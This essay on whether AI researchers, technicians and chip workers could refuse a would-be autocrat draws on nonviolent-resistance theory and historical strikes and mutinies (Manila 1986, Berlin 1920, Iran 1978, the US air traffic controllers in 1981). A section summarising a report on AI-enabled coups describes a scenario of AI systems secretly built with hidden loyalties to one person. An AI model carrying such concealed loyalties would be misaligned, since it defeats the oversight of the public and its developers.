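# Could the people who build and run AI refuse a ruler, as soldiers and officials once could?

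## Why rulers have depended on people who could refuse

A head of government cannot personally arrest a crowd, collect a tax or keep a power station running. Other people do these things on orders, and some of them sometimes refuse. Scholars of nonviolent resistance start from this dependence on soldiers, police and officials. If a ruler needs a group's cooperation to carry out a project, that group can stop the project by refusing to take part.

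If AI takes over the work of soldiers and clerks, a ruler may no longer need the people who once held that veto. But AI also depends on researchers to design it, technicians to keep it running, guards and security engineers to protect it, and factory workers to make its chips. To judge whether these workers could refuse a ruler as a colonel or a tax official once could, we need to understand how the older kind of refusal worked.

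### Power as cooperation

The best-known account is in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp. Horgan, in *How to Resist an Unjust Regime Nonviolently*, finds the idea earlier, in Hume, Gandhi and Tolstoy. Tolstoy asked how thirty thousand Englishmen could have subdued two hundred million Indians, and concluded that the Indians had enslaved themselves.

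What Sharp added was an inventory. Power is "not intrinsic" to rulers, wrote Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*; they draw it from the society they govern, through six sources:

- authority, meaning the belief among subjects that the ruler has a right to command
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
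- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can impose

Sharp argues that a ruler needs staff to use the last item, punishment, against anyone who withdraws the other five. Loyal police can coerce a disloyal public, but then the ruler depends on the police. In the excerpts that make up the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Social Power and Political Freedom* (2016), Sharp lists the ruler's paid "helpers" and agents separately from the general population, and both groups can withdraw their cooperation.

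Sharp argues that people must do more than dislike a tyrant to bring him down. Their refusal has to be widespread, continue under repression and have organisations behind it, because a ruler can deal with isolated objectors one at a time. Horgan's example is Norway in 1942, where the puppet leader Vidkun Quisling ordered teachers into a fascist corporation. As many as ten thousand of the country's twelve thousand teachers refused. Quisling had a thousand of them arrested and sent to camps, but the rest held out and he gave in.

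According to Sharp, how badly refusal hurts a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions stop cooperating, and how much the ruler needed them. The last condition matters most for what follows, because courage and numbers do little for a group whose work the ruler can do without.

Robert Helvey, a retired US Army infantry officer who took up Sharp's ideas after meeting him at Harvard, turned the theory into something closer to a planning manual. In *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*, Helvey (2004) calls the organisations and institutions through which the six sources of power reach a ruler "pillars of support". They include the police, the military, the civil service, the media, business, youth, workers and religious bodies. Helvey emphasises skills, pointing out that an American president knows little or nothing about maintaining aircraft, administering maritime law or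 servicing a communications network, and can govern only because other people have these skills.

The groups a ruler depends on differ in how readily they withdraw their support. Police usually live among the people they police, and Helvey retells Sharp's stories of Norwegian officers under German occupation, who in one case sent word to a wanted man of the exact minute they would come to arrest him. Soldiers often live apart, with their own housing, shops and schools, and feel less connected to the public. Civil servants depend on the government for their livelihood, and Helvey expects few of them to oppose it openly until other groups' support has visibly weakened.

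Rulers also know all this. Helvey notes that governments in Burma in 1988 and China in 1989 sent in army units from outside the area because they thought those units were more reliable than local forces. Replacing people who might refuse is therefore an old tactic, but until now the replacements have been other people, who might also refuse.

### Manila, 24 February 1986

The fall of Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines, shows how the people a ruler depends on can veto him. On 22 February 1986, two weeks after a disputed election, his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, broke with him. They ended up in Camp Crame, a military compound in Manila, with several hundred dissident officers, and huge crowds filled the roads around it.

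Marcos sent the marines. On 23 February their commandant, Artemio Tadiar, led about 1,650 men and 45-ton tracked landing vehicles towards the rebels, but halted when he met the crowd. He recalled in the Inquirer's *TADIAR* that he could have driven through, but did not want to go down in history as the "Butcher of Ortigas Avenue".

The next morning a second column got through. Colonel Braulio Balbas, Tadiar's deputy, set up howitzers and mortars on a golf course in the neighbouring camp, about 200 metres from the rebel headquarters. The Inquirer's *Forgotten heroes of 1986 Edsa revolt* (2014) bases its account on the report Balbas filed a few days later. At 9:00 Major General Josephus Ramas, the army commander, ordered him to fire, and Balbas answered that he was still positioning the guns. Ramas repeated the order at 9:20 and got the same answer. At 9:30 Balbas called Tadiar to ask whether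 the palace had approved the order. Tadiar got back to him with confirmation. When Balbas objected that the shells would kill thousands of civilians, Tadiar told him to use his discretion. Ramas ordered him to fire again at 9:40, and Balbas again said he was still positioning the guns. Late in the morning Tadiar called the brigade back to base, where Balbas lost command of it.

The evidence conflicts on whether Marcos wanted the attack. On television that same morning, he told his chief of staff, General Fabian Ver, "My order is not to attack." But Ver privately told Tadiar that Marcos had approved the order to fire, according to StuartXchange, a website that collects press and book accounts of the revolt hour by hour. The confusion helped Balbas, because he could ask for confirmation without yet disobeying anyone.

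His superiors looked for a way around him. Ramas told Balbas that another general was flying in to supervise the bombardment, and an order went out to send helicopters for a force of Rangers. But Marcos was already losing the air force. Soon after six that morning, Colonel Antonio Sotelo had landed a wing of helicopter gunships inside Camp Crame and changed sides. Around midday his crews shot up five helicopters on the ground at the air base that was to provide the Rangers' transport. When Ver radioed the jet fighters over the palace and ordered them to bomb the camp, the squadron commander replied that he was proceeding to bomb the palace. Marcos fell the next day. Sawin counts sixteen deaths in the four days of the revolt.

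Balbas had every reason to present the delay as deliberate, because he addressed his report to Ramos, who had just won and was now chief of staff. He was also under pressure from the rebels. Their units had quietly boxed in his marines, and one of Ramos's men remembered that Ramos got Balbas's wife and children to telephone and say they were in the crowd. Still, the accounts agree that he stalled and that this blocked the attack. He could do this with only a thousand men because he was in the right place and because the other officers who might have replaced him were refusing too.

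In Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989, the authorities had about 8,000 police, troops and militia ready to prevent a demonstration, but more than 70,000 people marched. Hertle argues in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* that the unexpected size of the crowd broke the will to act. At 6:35 p.m. the local police chief obtained the interior minister's decision that the police chief's forces should only protect themselves, so their retreat was authorised. Some people in the lower ranks had already withdrawn by staying at home, and five companies of the factory militia turned out at between 40 and 58 per cent of their strength. An absence of that size is a refusal even if nobody announces it, though nobody can say whether full ranks would have changed the outcome.

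The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member who objects to what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). If the members who care most also find it easiest to leave, the organisation loses its most effective critics. Sotelo's defection was exit. Balbas used voice when he argued with Tadiar, but most of what he did that morning fits neither word well, because he kept his post and did not do the job. This mattered because somebody else would have had the howitzers if he had resigned at 9:00.

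### If machines take the soldiers' place

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), describes how this dependence might end. Like Sharp, it starts from the point that even dictators rely on others, because force needs personnel, administration needs civil servants and an economy needs workers, and this spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Rulers have to win and keep the allegiance of human subordinates, but AI systems could be designed to be loyal. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, since AI could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could eventually do without even the allies who had helped in the coup.

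Forethought's argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its report describes such systems as far beyond those of 2025. It also doesn't expect machines to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But a ruler may not need to automate everything. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. By that reasoning, Marcos would have needed only enough obedient machines to operate the guns on one golf course.

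One reply is that people must still build and run the AI. A robot battalion has no one like Balbas in it, but people design it, maintain its software and make its chips. Perhaps rulers would still depend on people, but on those in laboratories and data centers instead of those in barracks.

That reply is plausible, but it has at least two weak points. First, the builders may also be replaceable. Forethought describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces employees with obedient AI systems and has those systems build hidden loyalties into the next generation, without any other human knowing. How close that is depends on how much of the work AI systems can already do. Second, Balbas got his order with the crowd in front of him, whereas an engineer who helps make a general-purpose system may finish the work years before a ruler misuses it, and may not know that anyone will.

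### The people behind an AI system

The timing matters more for some parts of the work than for others. An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to its input. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips, until its outputs come closer to what its developers want. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer questions or carry out tasks, which also takes chips and electricity every time. A data center is a building that houses the computers for both, along with their power supply, cooling and network connections. A fab is a factory that makes the chips.

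Researchers and engineers design AI models, write the code that trains them, test them and fix what goes wrong. Their refusal would have the most effect on models that do not exist yet. If they all stopped work, progress on new models would stall, but the weights of existing models would remain on disk, and anyone with a copy, the hardware and some competent operators could keep using them.

Security staff decide who can reach that file, watch for intruders and guard against theft by rivals or foreign states. A model would keep running without them for a while, but the risk of theft and sabotage would grow. In a dispute, they could also use the controls that keep spies out to shut out colleagues who refuse.

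Data-center technicians replace failed parts, trace faults in cabling and keep the power and cooling working. They resemble the soldiers in Manila more than anyone else in the AI workforce does, because a ruler using AI against a crowd needs the machines to work that day. But spare capacity and automatic controls can keep a well-built data center running for some time after its staff walk out, and a technician in the building may be unable to tell one customer's task from another's.

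Workers in chip fabs, and at the companies that make the fabs' machines, are further back in the supply chain. Few firms can make the most advanced chips or the equipment for making them, and many of their workers live outside the countries whose governments want the chips. Their refusal would take effect slowly, because a ruler with full data centers would feel the loss only as the existing chips wore out and rivals got better ones.

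Data workers produce training data by writing example answers, labeling images and grading a model's responses. Many are contractors for firms that sell this work to AI developers. They can spoil or withhold material for the next round of training, but this doesn't affect a model already in use. They may also never learn which company ordered the work, let alone which government will use the resulting model.

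## What a group of workers needs in order to hold a veto

Many people do useful work for a government but have no power to stop it. A group of workers holds a veto only if the ruler's project depends on their work and no other person or machine can take it over in time. Enough of them must also be willing to refuse, able to do so together, and able to hold out for longer than the ruler can manage without them.

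Colonel Balbas met these conditions in Manila and needed to stall for only one morning. Engineers who refused to build a ruler's next AI model would probably have to hold out for much longer, since the ruler could keep using the existing one.

### Bargaining power

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined whether this was true in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Belfield studied campaigns by AI researchers and engineers between 2013 and 2019, and asked why some had succeeded and whether the success would last.

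In *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis define bargaining power as the ability to get the other side to accept one's own terms. It depends on how much each side can make the other lose by not agreeing, and how well it can limit its own losses. They list five factors, which labour economists use as a checklist for strikes and which Belfield later applied to AI staff.

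| Factor | Workers are stronger if | Belfield's view of AI staff in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | the employer cannot stockpile it | products need constant maintenance, and consumer companies fear bad publicity |
| Technology of production | the work takes many people or rare skills | replacements are hard to find, and a skeleton crew could not carry on |
| Economic conditions | replacement workers are scarce | high salaries show that demand exceeds supply |
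| Structure of bargaining | their union is large compared with the employer | few belong to a union, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say |
| Commitment | few would cross a picket line | many seem willing to leave over a matter of principle |

Four of the five favoured the staff, although some of the evidence was thin. For commitment, Belfield cited a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16 per cent of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. But people who leave one at a time give the employer time to fill each post. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce they were. Belfield expected universities to train many more, and thought that if companies moved from research towards applying what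 they already had, they might not need such skilled people.

These disputes were also with companies, and some of the staff's advantages are smaller against a ruler. Consumers can embarrass Google, but Belfield notes that a firm like Palantir, a data-analysis company with a few large clients, has less to fear from them. A security ministry presumably has even less to fear. A ruler can also keep using a finished model while researchers strike. Belfield counted AI products as difficult to stockpile, which is reasonable for a search engine that needs daily attention but not for a finished model.

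Workers' power also depends on the law. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out that a government can strengthen unions by forbidding employers to replace strikers permanently, or weaken them by outlawing boycotts of an employer's business partners. In an ordinary strike, the government makes these rules for two other parties, but a ruler whom workers refuse may be able to rewrite them during the dispute.

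### Position and organisation

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguishes two kinds of worker power in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Workers get "structural" power from their place in the economy, and "associational" power from unions, parties and other collective organisations.

*Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, divides structural power further into marketplace power and workplace power. Workers have marketplace power if their skills are scarce, if unemployment is low or if they can live for a while without wages. They have workplace power if stopping their own small part of the work stops much more of it. *Workers’ power under global capitalism* (Selwyn, 2007), a review of Silver's book, gives the example of a car factory that assembles components as soon as its workshops make them. If one workshop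 stops work, it can halt the whole factory, and then the factories that supply it.

An AI researcher with rare skills and large savings has marketplace power. A data-center technician may be much easier to replace in general but still have workplace power on a night when the computers fail and nobody else on site can repair them. Marketplace power makes it easy to leave for another job, but leaving does little to stop a project if everyone else stays. To use workplace power, a person usually has to be there and refuse to do the work.

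New technology can reduce one kind of power and increase the other. Silver writes that early observers of the assembly line expected it to end labour movements, because it made craft skills obsolete and brought in workers with little in common. It did reduce marketplace power, but it also allowed a few well-placed people to shut down a plant, and mass-production workers went on to build strong unions. Automation could do something similar in AI, leaving fewer engineers with more depending on each of them. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, though, because assembly lines still needed thousands of workers.

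Silver also describes how, as wars between the great powers grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, governments came to depend on workers both in the factories and at the front. Workers used this dependence to press their demands, and governments extended workers' rights to keep them loyal. In 1914 most workers backed their own countries, and the international socialist movement collapsed. Workers had plenty of structural power, but few wanted to use it to stop the war.

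Associational power matters because a refusal often fails if too few people join, but Silver says rather little about it, as Selwyn complains. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the sociological theory of critical mass, according to which collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start. Reis also thinks resistance among AI workers has lessened in recent years, a view based partly on non-academic reports.

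### A third player

In political science, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition can be a veto player. Change gets harder as the number of veto players rises, as their views move further apart, and as each group becomes more united.

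Belfield uses this to explain the American argument over military AI, particularly lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves. The government and company managers seem to have believed they needed only each other's agreement. Then Google's employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and the company decided not to renew it. Belfield concludes that the staff had been a third player all along.

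A constitution can require a parliament's consent even when a president could easily govern without it. Engineers who build and run AI have no such guarantee, so they lose their veto if their employer finds replacements, even if no law changes.

A veto of this kind also protects the status quo. When Belfield wrote, most of the AI community did not work on autonomous weapons, so staff could keep things that way by declining to start. Once a ruler has a working system, it is too late for that, and staff have to stop something already under way.

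Finally, Tsebelis assumes that a group agrees by majority vote. In one workplace, 60 per cent of the workers may refuse and fail to stop anything, while in another, two people may be enough.

### How many have to refuse

A simple calculation shows why. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the authors above. Suppose an operation has N staff and a minimum crew of m, meaning that it needs at least m people to keep going at an acceptable level. The ruler can find r replacements in time. If a share q of the staff refuses, (1 − q)N people remain, and the work stops when

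(1 − q)N + r < m

which is the same as

q > 1 − (m − r)/N.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, needs at least 400 people to keep working, and has 100 replacements available. The ruler needs 300 of the original staff to stay, so the work stops only if more than 70 per cent refuse. If automation cuts the minimum crew to 150, the ruler needs only 50 of the original staff, and more than 95 per cent must refuse. If the ruler can also find 150 replacements instead of 100, the work continues even if all the original staff walk out.

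An employer can also weaken a veto by hiring more people than the work requires. If the staff doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the minimum crew and the number of replacements stay the same, the share who must refuse rises from 70 to 85 per cent. An employer who expects refusals therefore has a reason to keep spare staff, even though this looks wasteful.

The number of replacements also grows with time. Suppose 80 per cent of the 1,000 workers refuse and the work needs at least 400 people. The 200 who stay and the 100 replacements leave the ruler 100 people short, so the work stops. If the ruler can train another 50 people each week, work can resume after two weeks. Whether the strike achieves anything depends on what the ruler needed to do in those two weeks.

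A high threshold is also hard to reach because each person has to guess what the others will do. If 70 per cent must refuse and only half do, the refusers may lose their jobs without stopping anything. Some people who would join a successful refusal will therefore stay at work. A union, or even a reliable count of who is willing, helps because it lets people find out whether enough others would join before anyone takes the risk.

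The formula wrongly treats staff as interchangeable. A company may have thousands of engineers but only a dozen who know how to restart a particular system. It makes more sense to apply the formula separately to each essential task. If any one of those tasks stops, the whole operation stops, so the refusers' best chance may lie with a very small group.

### Small groups

If work depends on 20 people, each of them indispensable, a single refusal stops it. If each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. With five people, it is about 41 per cent. A ruler worried about refusal would therefore prefer to depend on five people rather than 20.

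If one reliable substitute could do any of the jobs, at least two people would have to refuse. The chance of that is about 61 per cent in the group of 20 and only 8 per cent in the group of five.

Assuming that workers decide independently overstates the chance that at least one will refuse, because colleagues hear the same news and have often passed the same loyalty screening. If screening reduced each person's chance of refusing to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one refusal among the 20 would be about 18 per cent. If they all followed one respected colleague, the chance would equal that colleague's chance of refusing, however large the group was.

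Small groups are also cheaper to buy off. A ruler with $10 billion to spend on loyalty could pay 100,000 people $100,000 each, which many well-paid engineers could turn down. The same money would pay 1,000 people $10 million each.

This is close to selectorate theory, which explains how leaders stay in office by looking at whom they have to keep happy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, call the people whose support keeps a ruler in power the "winning coalition", drawn from a larger "selectorate" of everyone who has some chance of joining it. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. A ruler with so few essential supporters can afford to give each of them a lot. If a ruler needs millions of supporters, the private rewards become too small to matter, and it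 is better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as schools and courts.

Essential supporters also stay loyal because they fear that the next ruler will not need them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) model this formally in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In their model, W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. Any member who defects to a challenger brings the ruler down but has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, while a member who stays is certain to keep the private reward. In each later period, the current ruler's promise is therefore worth more than the challenger's by (1 − W/S) times the value of that reward.

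If 1,000 supporters come from a pool of 100,000, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of keeping a place among them. Shrinking the pool to 2,000 raises the chance to 50 per cent and makes defecting much less frightening. The Soviet Union's pool was extremely large. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, nearly any citizen could in principle rise to the top, so the leadership had substitutes for anyone disloyal.

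In AI, the selectorate would be roughly everyone able to do the essential engineering. If their skills are scarce, an engineer who refuses is hard to replace, and the next government will probably want to hire them. A ruler would want to choose a small crew from a large pool. Training many more engineers would enlarge the pool, and so would AI tools that let an average programmer do an expert's work.

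Needing few workers could also affect everyone outside the crew. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income that takes little labour to produce, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to respond by providing more public goods and democratising. If AI produced a large income with few workers, it might affect a government as oil does, but their data did not cover this case.

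*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory, questions the concepts of *selectorate* and *winning coalition* in autocracies where no formal institutions decide who takes over. The theory also fits engineers imperfectly, because it describes supporters choosing between a ruler and a rival, whereas an engineer who refuses to maintain a surveillance system may have no rival in mind. I think the theory is more useful for estimating how much a ruler must give supporters to keep them loyal than for predicting whether someone will refuse.

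Gehlbach, a political scientist, has modelled the relationship between dictators and their deputies. In the model, a weak ruler may have to share so much with a capable deputy to prevent a coup that having one isn't worthwhile. Gehlbach gives the example of Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man. A ruler might likewise avoid relying on an indispensable chief engineer and accept a worse AI system that more people can run.

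### What soldiers can do that engineers can't

Engineers who stop work are like army units that stay in barracks, because the ruler loses their help but the opposition doesn't gain it. When Colonel Sotelo landed his helicopter gunships in Camp Crame, Marcos lost them and the rebels gained them. If three of a ruler's ten equal army units stay in barracks, the ruler has seven units against none, but if those three change sides, it is seven against three.

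Engineers can join the opposition, as soldiers can, but they bring much less with them. The opposition may need months to turn their knowledge into anything useful. Even if an engineer took a copy of a model, the ruler would still have the original, and the opposition would need a data center to run the copy.

Soldiers can also defend themselves after they refuse. The officers in Camp Crame had weapons as well as a crowd around them. If police come to a laboratory to arrest the organisers of a strike, the engineers need others to protect them, such as a court the police still obey or police officers who also refuse. Their veto may therefore depend on other groups and institutions the ruler relies on resisting at the same time.

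Still, engineers can do more than stop work. They often know what a system can do before the public does, and can explain it to legislators, judges or journalists. They can decline to train their replacements, or advise institutions that are trying to restrain the ruler. Belfield counts setting technical standards, private talks with decision-makers and boycotts among the AI community's methods. In 2018, 50 researchers pledged not to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, fearing that its joint centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST did not employ them, but it soon responded with a public commitment not to work on such weapons. A university that cares about its reputation is easier to pressure than a dictator, though.

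Engineers, unlike soldiers, can also act long before anyone gives an order, because they help design the system. They can press for one that refuses illegal commands, or that needs several people's approval for dangerous ones. But an engineer who hides a private means of control in a government's AI, even as a safeguard, has done much the same thing as the company head in Forethought's scenario, who has hidden loyalties built into the next generation of models. Colleagues and outside inspectors can check an open safeguard. A ruler can see it too and may order its removal, but will then need engineers willing to remove it.

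## Technical workers who stopped a government, and some who were replaced

Bank officials, oil workers and air traffic controllers have refused to do work a government needed. Some helped bring the government down, while others lost their jobs and the work continued without them. No group of engineers has yet tried to stop a ruler by refusing to run AI, so these older strikes are the closest available evidence.

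### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920, soldiers led by Walther von Lüttwitz, a senior general, and Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, marched into Berlin to overthrow the German republic. The two men wanted a right-wing regime that would refuse to make the army cuts that the Treaty of Versailles required. According to Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*, the rebels had 5,000 men and the defence minister had 2,000 to oppose them. The army's leaders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so President Friedrich Ebert and his cabinet fled.

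Kapp now had the government buildings but could not get much done. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories, when he tried to issue a proclamation, his press chief had vanished and nobody could find a typist or a typewriter. Few people would accept a post in his cabinet. At the state bank, the officials authorized to release money refused to sign the forms. Kapp's government ordered its own representatives to take the money, by force if necessary, but they refused to become "official bank robbers".

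The unions called a general strike, which began on Sunday 14 March. Catholic and liberal unions joined the socialist ones, and Berlin soon had no trams, buses, gas or electricity. More than 12 million people across Germany stopped work over three days, according to German History in Documents and Images.

On 15 March Kapp's government threatened strike leaders and pickets with death. It also sent substitute workers, the Technical Emergency Corps, to restore water and electricity, and they clashed with the public. Some of Kapp's colleagues wanted to shoot union leaders. Kapp and Lüttwitz were unwilling to turn the army on Berliners, and most of the troops had lost hope in them. A battalion mutinied on the night of 16 March, the security police demanded Kapp's resignation the next morning, and by six that evening the coup was over, less than five days after it began.

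It is hard to say how much of this the strikers achieved alone. Some officers disobeyed Kapp from the start, although German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin* notes that the army did nothing to stop him. But officials began refusing on the first day and the strike spread on the second, before the Berlin mutinies on the fourth and fifth. This sequence suggests that the stoppage helped to turn the soldiers against Kapp, since they could see that the government they were guarding had no money and hardly anyone obeyed it.

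The officials also had another government to obey, an advantage that people under an established dictator lack. Ebert's government still existed outside Berlin and refused to compromise, so a bank official who turned Kapp away was obeying the lawful president. An engineer who refuses to help an elected leader abuse his power may have no other government to obey.

The strikers had less influence over what came next. Many stayed on strike after Kapp resigned, hoping for further concessions. They won a reorganised cabinet but not all their economic demands. An essay in the journal Revolutionary History concludes that the putsch ended in defeat for the working class, not the army.

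### Iran, 1978–79

Kapp had been in office for a few days, whereas Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had reigned since 1941. The Shah had a large army and a feared secret police, SAVAK, but his government depended heavily on oil. Before the strikes, Iran produced an average of 6.05 million barrels a day and exported about 5 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*.

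Peyman Jafari, a historian who interviewed 20 of the oil workers, gives the most detailed account of the strikes in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018). According to Jafari, the first strikes came in September 1978, and by early November about 37,000 workers were on strike in the south. Production fell to little more than a million barrels a day. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* put production at 1.5 million barrels a day and lost revenue at about $60 million a day.

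The government sent in troops, who occupied the major wells and refineries on 31 October. Over the next few weeks it accepted most of the strikers' economic demands, raised wages by 22 per cent and arrested about 200 strike leaders. Soldiers forced some people back to work at bayonet point. The army also brought in retired workers and navy technicians, with mixed results. At the Aghajari oil field the navy men did an estimated $3 million of damage, partly because they lacked basic knowledge, such as which way the oil was supposed to flow through the pipelines. Still, production was nearly normal by 24 November, probably less because of the substitutes than because of the strikers whom the government had paid or frightened into going back.

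In December the oil workers walked out again, after Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, had called for a national strike. They now demanded that the Shah leave. The first figure below comes from the Heritage Foundation and the rest from Jafari.

| Date in 1978 | Barrels a day | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before October | 6.05 million | average output before the long stoppages |
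| Early November | just over 1 million | about 37,000 workers were on strike in the south |
| 24 November | nearly normal | the government had used wage rises, arrests and troops |
| 4 December | 3.8 million | the second strike was spreading |
| Mid-December | well below 1 million | workers in a major oil field and key refinery staff had joined |
| 17 December | 2.2 million | the government had threatened to dismiss strikers |
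| 30 December | 250,000 | over 6,000 workers had resigned and foreign staff were leaving |

Some workers had much more power than others. At the huge Abadan refinery, the process workers, who ran the refining units, were among the last to strike. They walked out on 10 December, after colleagues had threatened them, burned their bus and beaten several of them. Some returned on 16 December, but their unit needed maintenance and the maintenance workers were still on strike, so production stopped anyway. Elsewhere, a supervisor could not persuade the staff of three production units to stop work. All three sent their oil through the same pipeline, so he and some colleagues closed a valve on it.

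The strikers could last for months partly because the state kept paying them. Iranian law let an employer lay off a worker after six days' unexcused absence, so many strikers came back on the fifth day, then left again. The authorities evicted some strikers from their company houses, but others kept theirs. In late December the Abadan managers tried to pay only those still working. The office staff who operated the payroll computers refused to calculate wages on that basis, and the managers had to let them calculate everyone's.

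The strikers also tried to keep public support. At a meeting on 30 October, their representatives agreed to keep producing 350,000 barrels a day for domestic use. This led to arguments throughout the strike, because nobody could be sure that the fuel was going to families and not to the army.

By late December the national oil company reported that there was little or no fuel left anywhere in the country. Jafari writes in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* that both the military and the ministries ran short. The strike had first reduced the Shah's income, and now it was affecting the soldiers he needed to end it.

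Mass protest had not been enough to remove the Shah. Demonstrations began in January 1978 and faded by June. When they revived, troops shot dozens of people in Tehran on 8 September. Later that month, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years. Jafari argues that the oil strikes then removed him by paralysing the state.

That is plausible, but the oil workers did not act alone. The army had broken their November strike, and in December they were part of a much wider movement that closed other workplaces and brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets. After gunmen killed an American oil executive and an Iranian official on 23 December, foreign employees fled, which ended the little oil production they had kept going.

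The army also outlasted the Shah, who left Iran on 16 January 1979. His last prime minister fell on 11 February, after air force technicians mutinied, crowds seized weapons and the generals declared the army neutral. The strike had badly weakened the government, but a united army might still have kept it in office longer.

The oil workers then lost control of their strike. On 29 December Khomeini had set up a committee to persuade some of them to produce fuel for the public. Within a month the committee was issuing export permits. The workers had dozens of local strike committees but no national organisation that could bargain with Khomeini. Some asked for a workers' representative on his revolutionary council but, according to *Centrality of class independence* (Jafari 2021), they had too little political weight to insist. The new rulers later repressed the oil workers' committees and banned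 them in 1982.

### Did oil make workers weaker?

Iran's strikes fit poorly with a well-known argument about energy and democracy. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers in industrial countries unusual power from the late nineteenth century. Mining needed huge numbers of people, who worked underground where managers could not easily watch them. Coal was heavy and travelled by rail and canal along a few fixed routes. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could each block those routes, and together they could stop an economy. Mitchell thinks this power helped them win the vote, union rights and social insurance.

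Producing oil took fewer workers than producing the same amount of energy from coal, and they worked above ground under closer supervision. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railwaymen had done for coal. Tankers could also change course at sea, so a buyer who lost one supplier could often turn to another. Mitchell argues that the shift from coal to oil therefore made it harder for workers to press political demands by interrupting the energy supply.

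In *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), Jafari objects that the Iranian strikes do not fit Mitchell's generalisation, because they were so large and played a central role in creating new centres of power. Oil workers made up only about 2.3 per cent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors' staff, yet their strikes did enormous damage to the state. Although the pipeline replaced railwaymen, a few people could still close its valve.

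Jafari also objects that Mitchell pays too much attention to physical conditions and too little to what the workers believed. Jafari argues that physical conditions cannot explain why the workers failed to build an independent national organisation, since they had an internal telephone network and could travel between sites. On this view, they failed because the strikes moved faster than they could plan, because they were divided by age, region and politics, and because many trusted Khomeini and saw no need for independence from him.

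British coal miners held out for months in 1926 and for almost a year in 1984–85, but lost both disputes. Before the 1984 strike, the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, which helped it wait out the strike.

Mitchell's argument still helps to explain who suffers when oil stops, because flexible routes protect buyers better than they protect the ruler of the producing country. The Shah's customers could look for oil elsewhere, but he could not sell oil that his workers had not pumped. His government also tried to use this flexibility as a buyer. In December 1978 it arranged for the oil company Mobil to ship in kerosene from an Italian refinery, but the shortages continued into January.

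A ruler who depends on one data center is vulnerable to a strike there, much as the Shah was to a strike in Iran's oil fields. If the ruler can move the work to other data centers or rent computers abroad, he is more like the Shah's customers, who could buy oil from other countries. Moving computing work is often faster than shipping oil, if other data centers have spare capacity.

### The American air traffic controllers, 1981

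On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. They worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the law forbade federal employees to strike. They seemed to be in a strong position, because new controllers needed long training and a mistake could kill hundreds of people. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Some did, and on 5 August he fired the rest, more than 11,000 people.

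The FAA had prepared for this. It staffed the control towers and radar centres with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Many supervisors had been controllers and knew the equipment, unlike the Iranian navy men.

The FAA also reduced the amount of work by making airlines cut their schedules at the busiest airports and spreading flights out so that fewer planes needed attention at once. Airlines cancelled around half of their flights at first, but were soon back to roughly three-quarters of the normal number. The reduced service could run with far fewer staff than usual.

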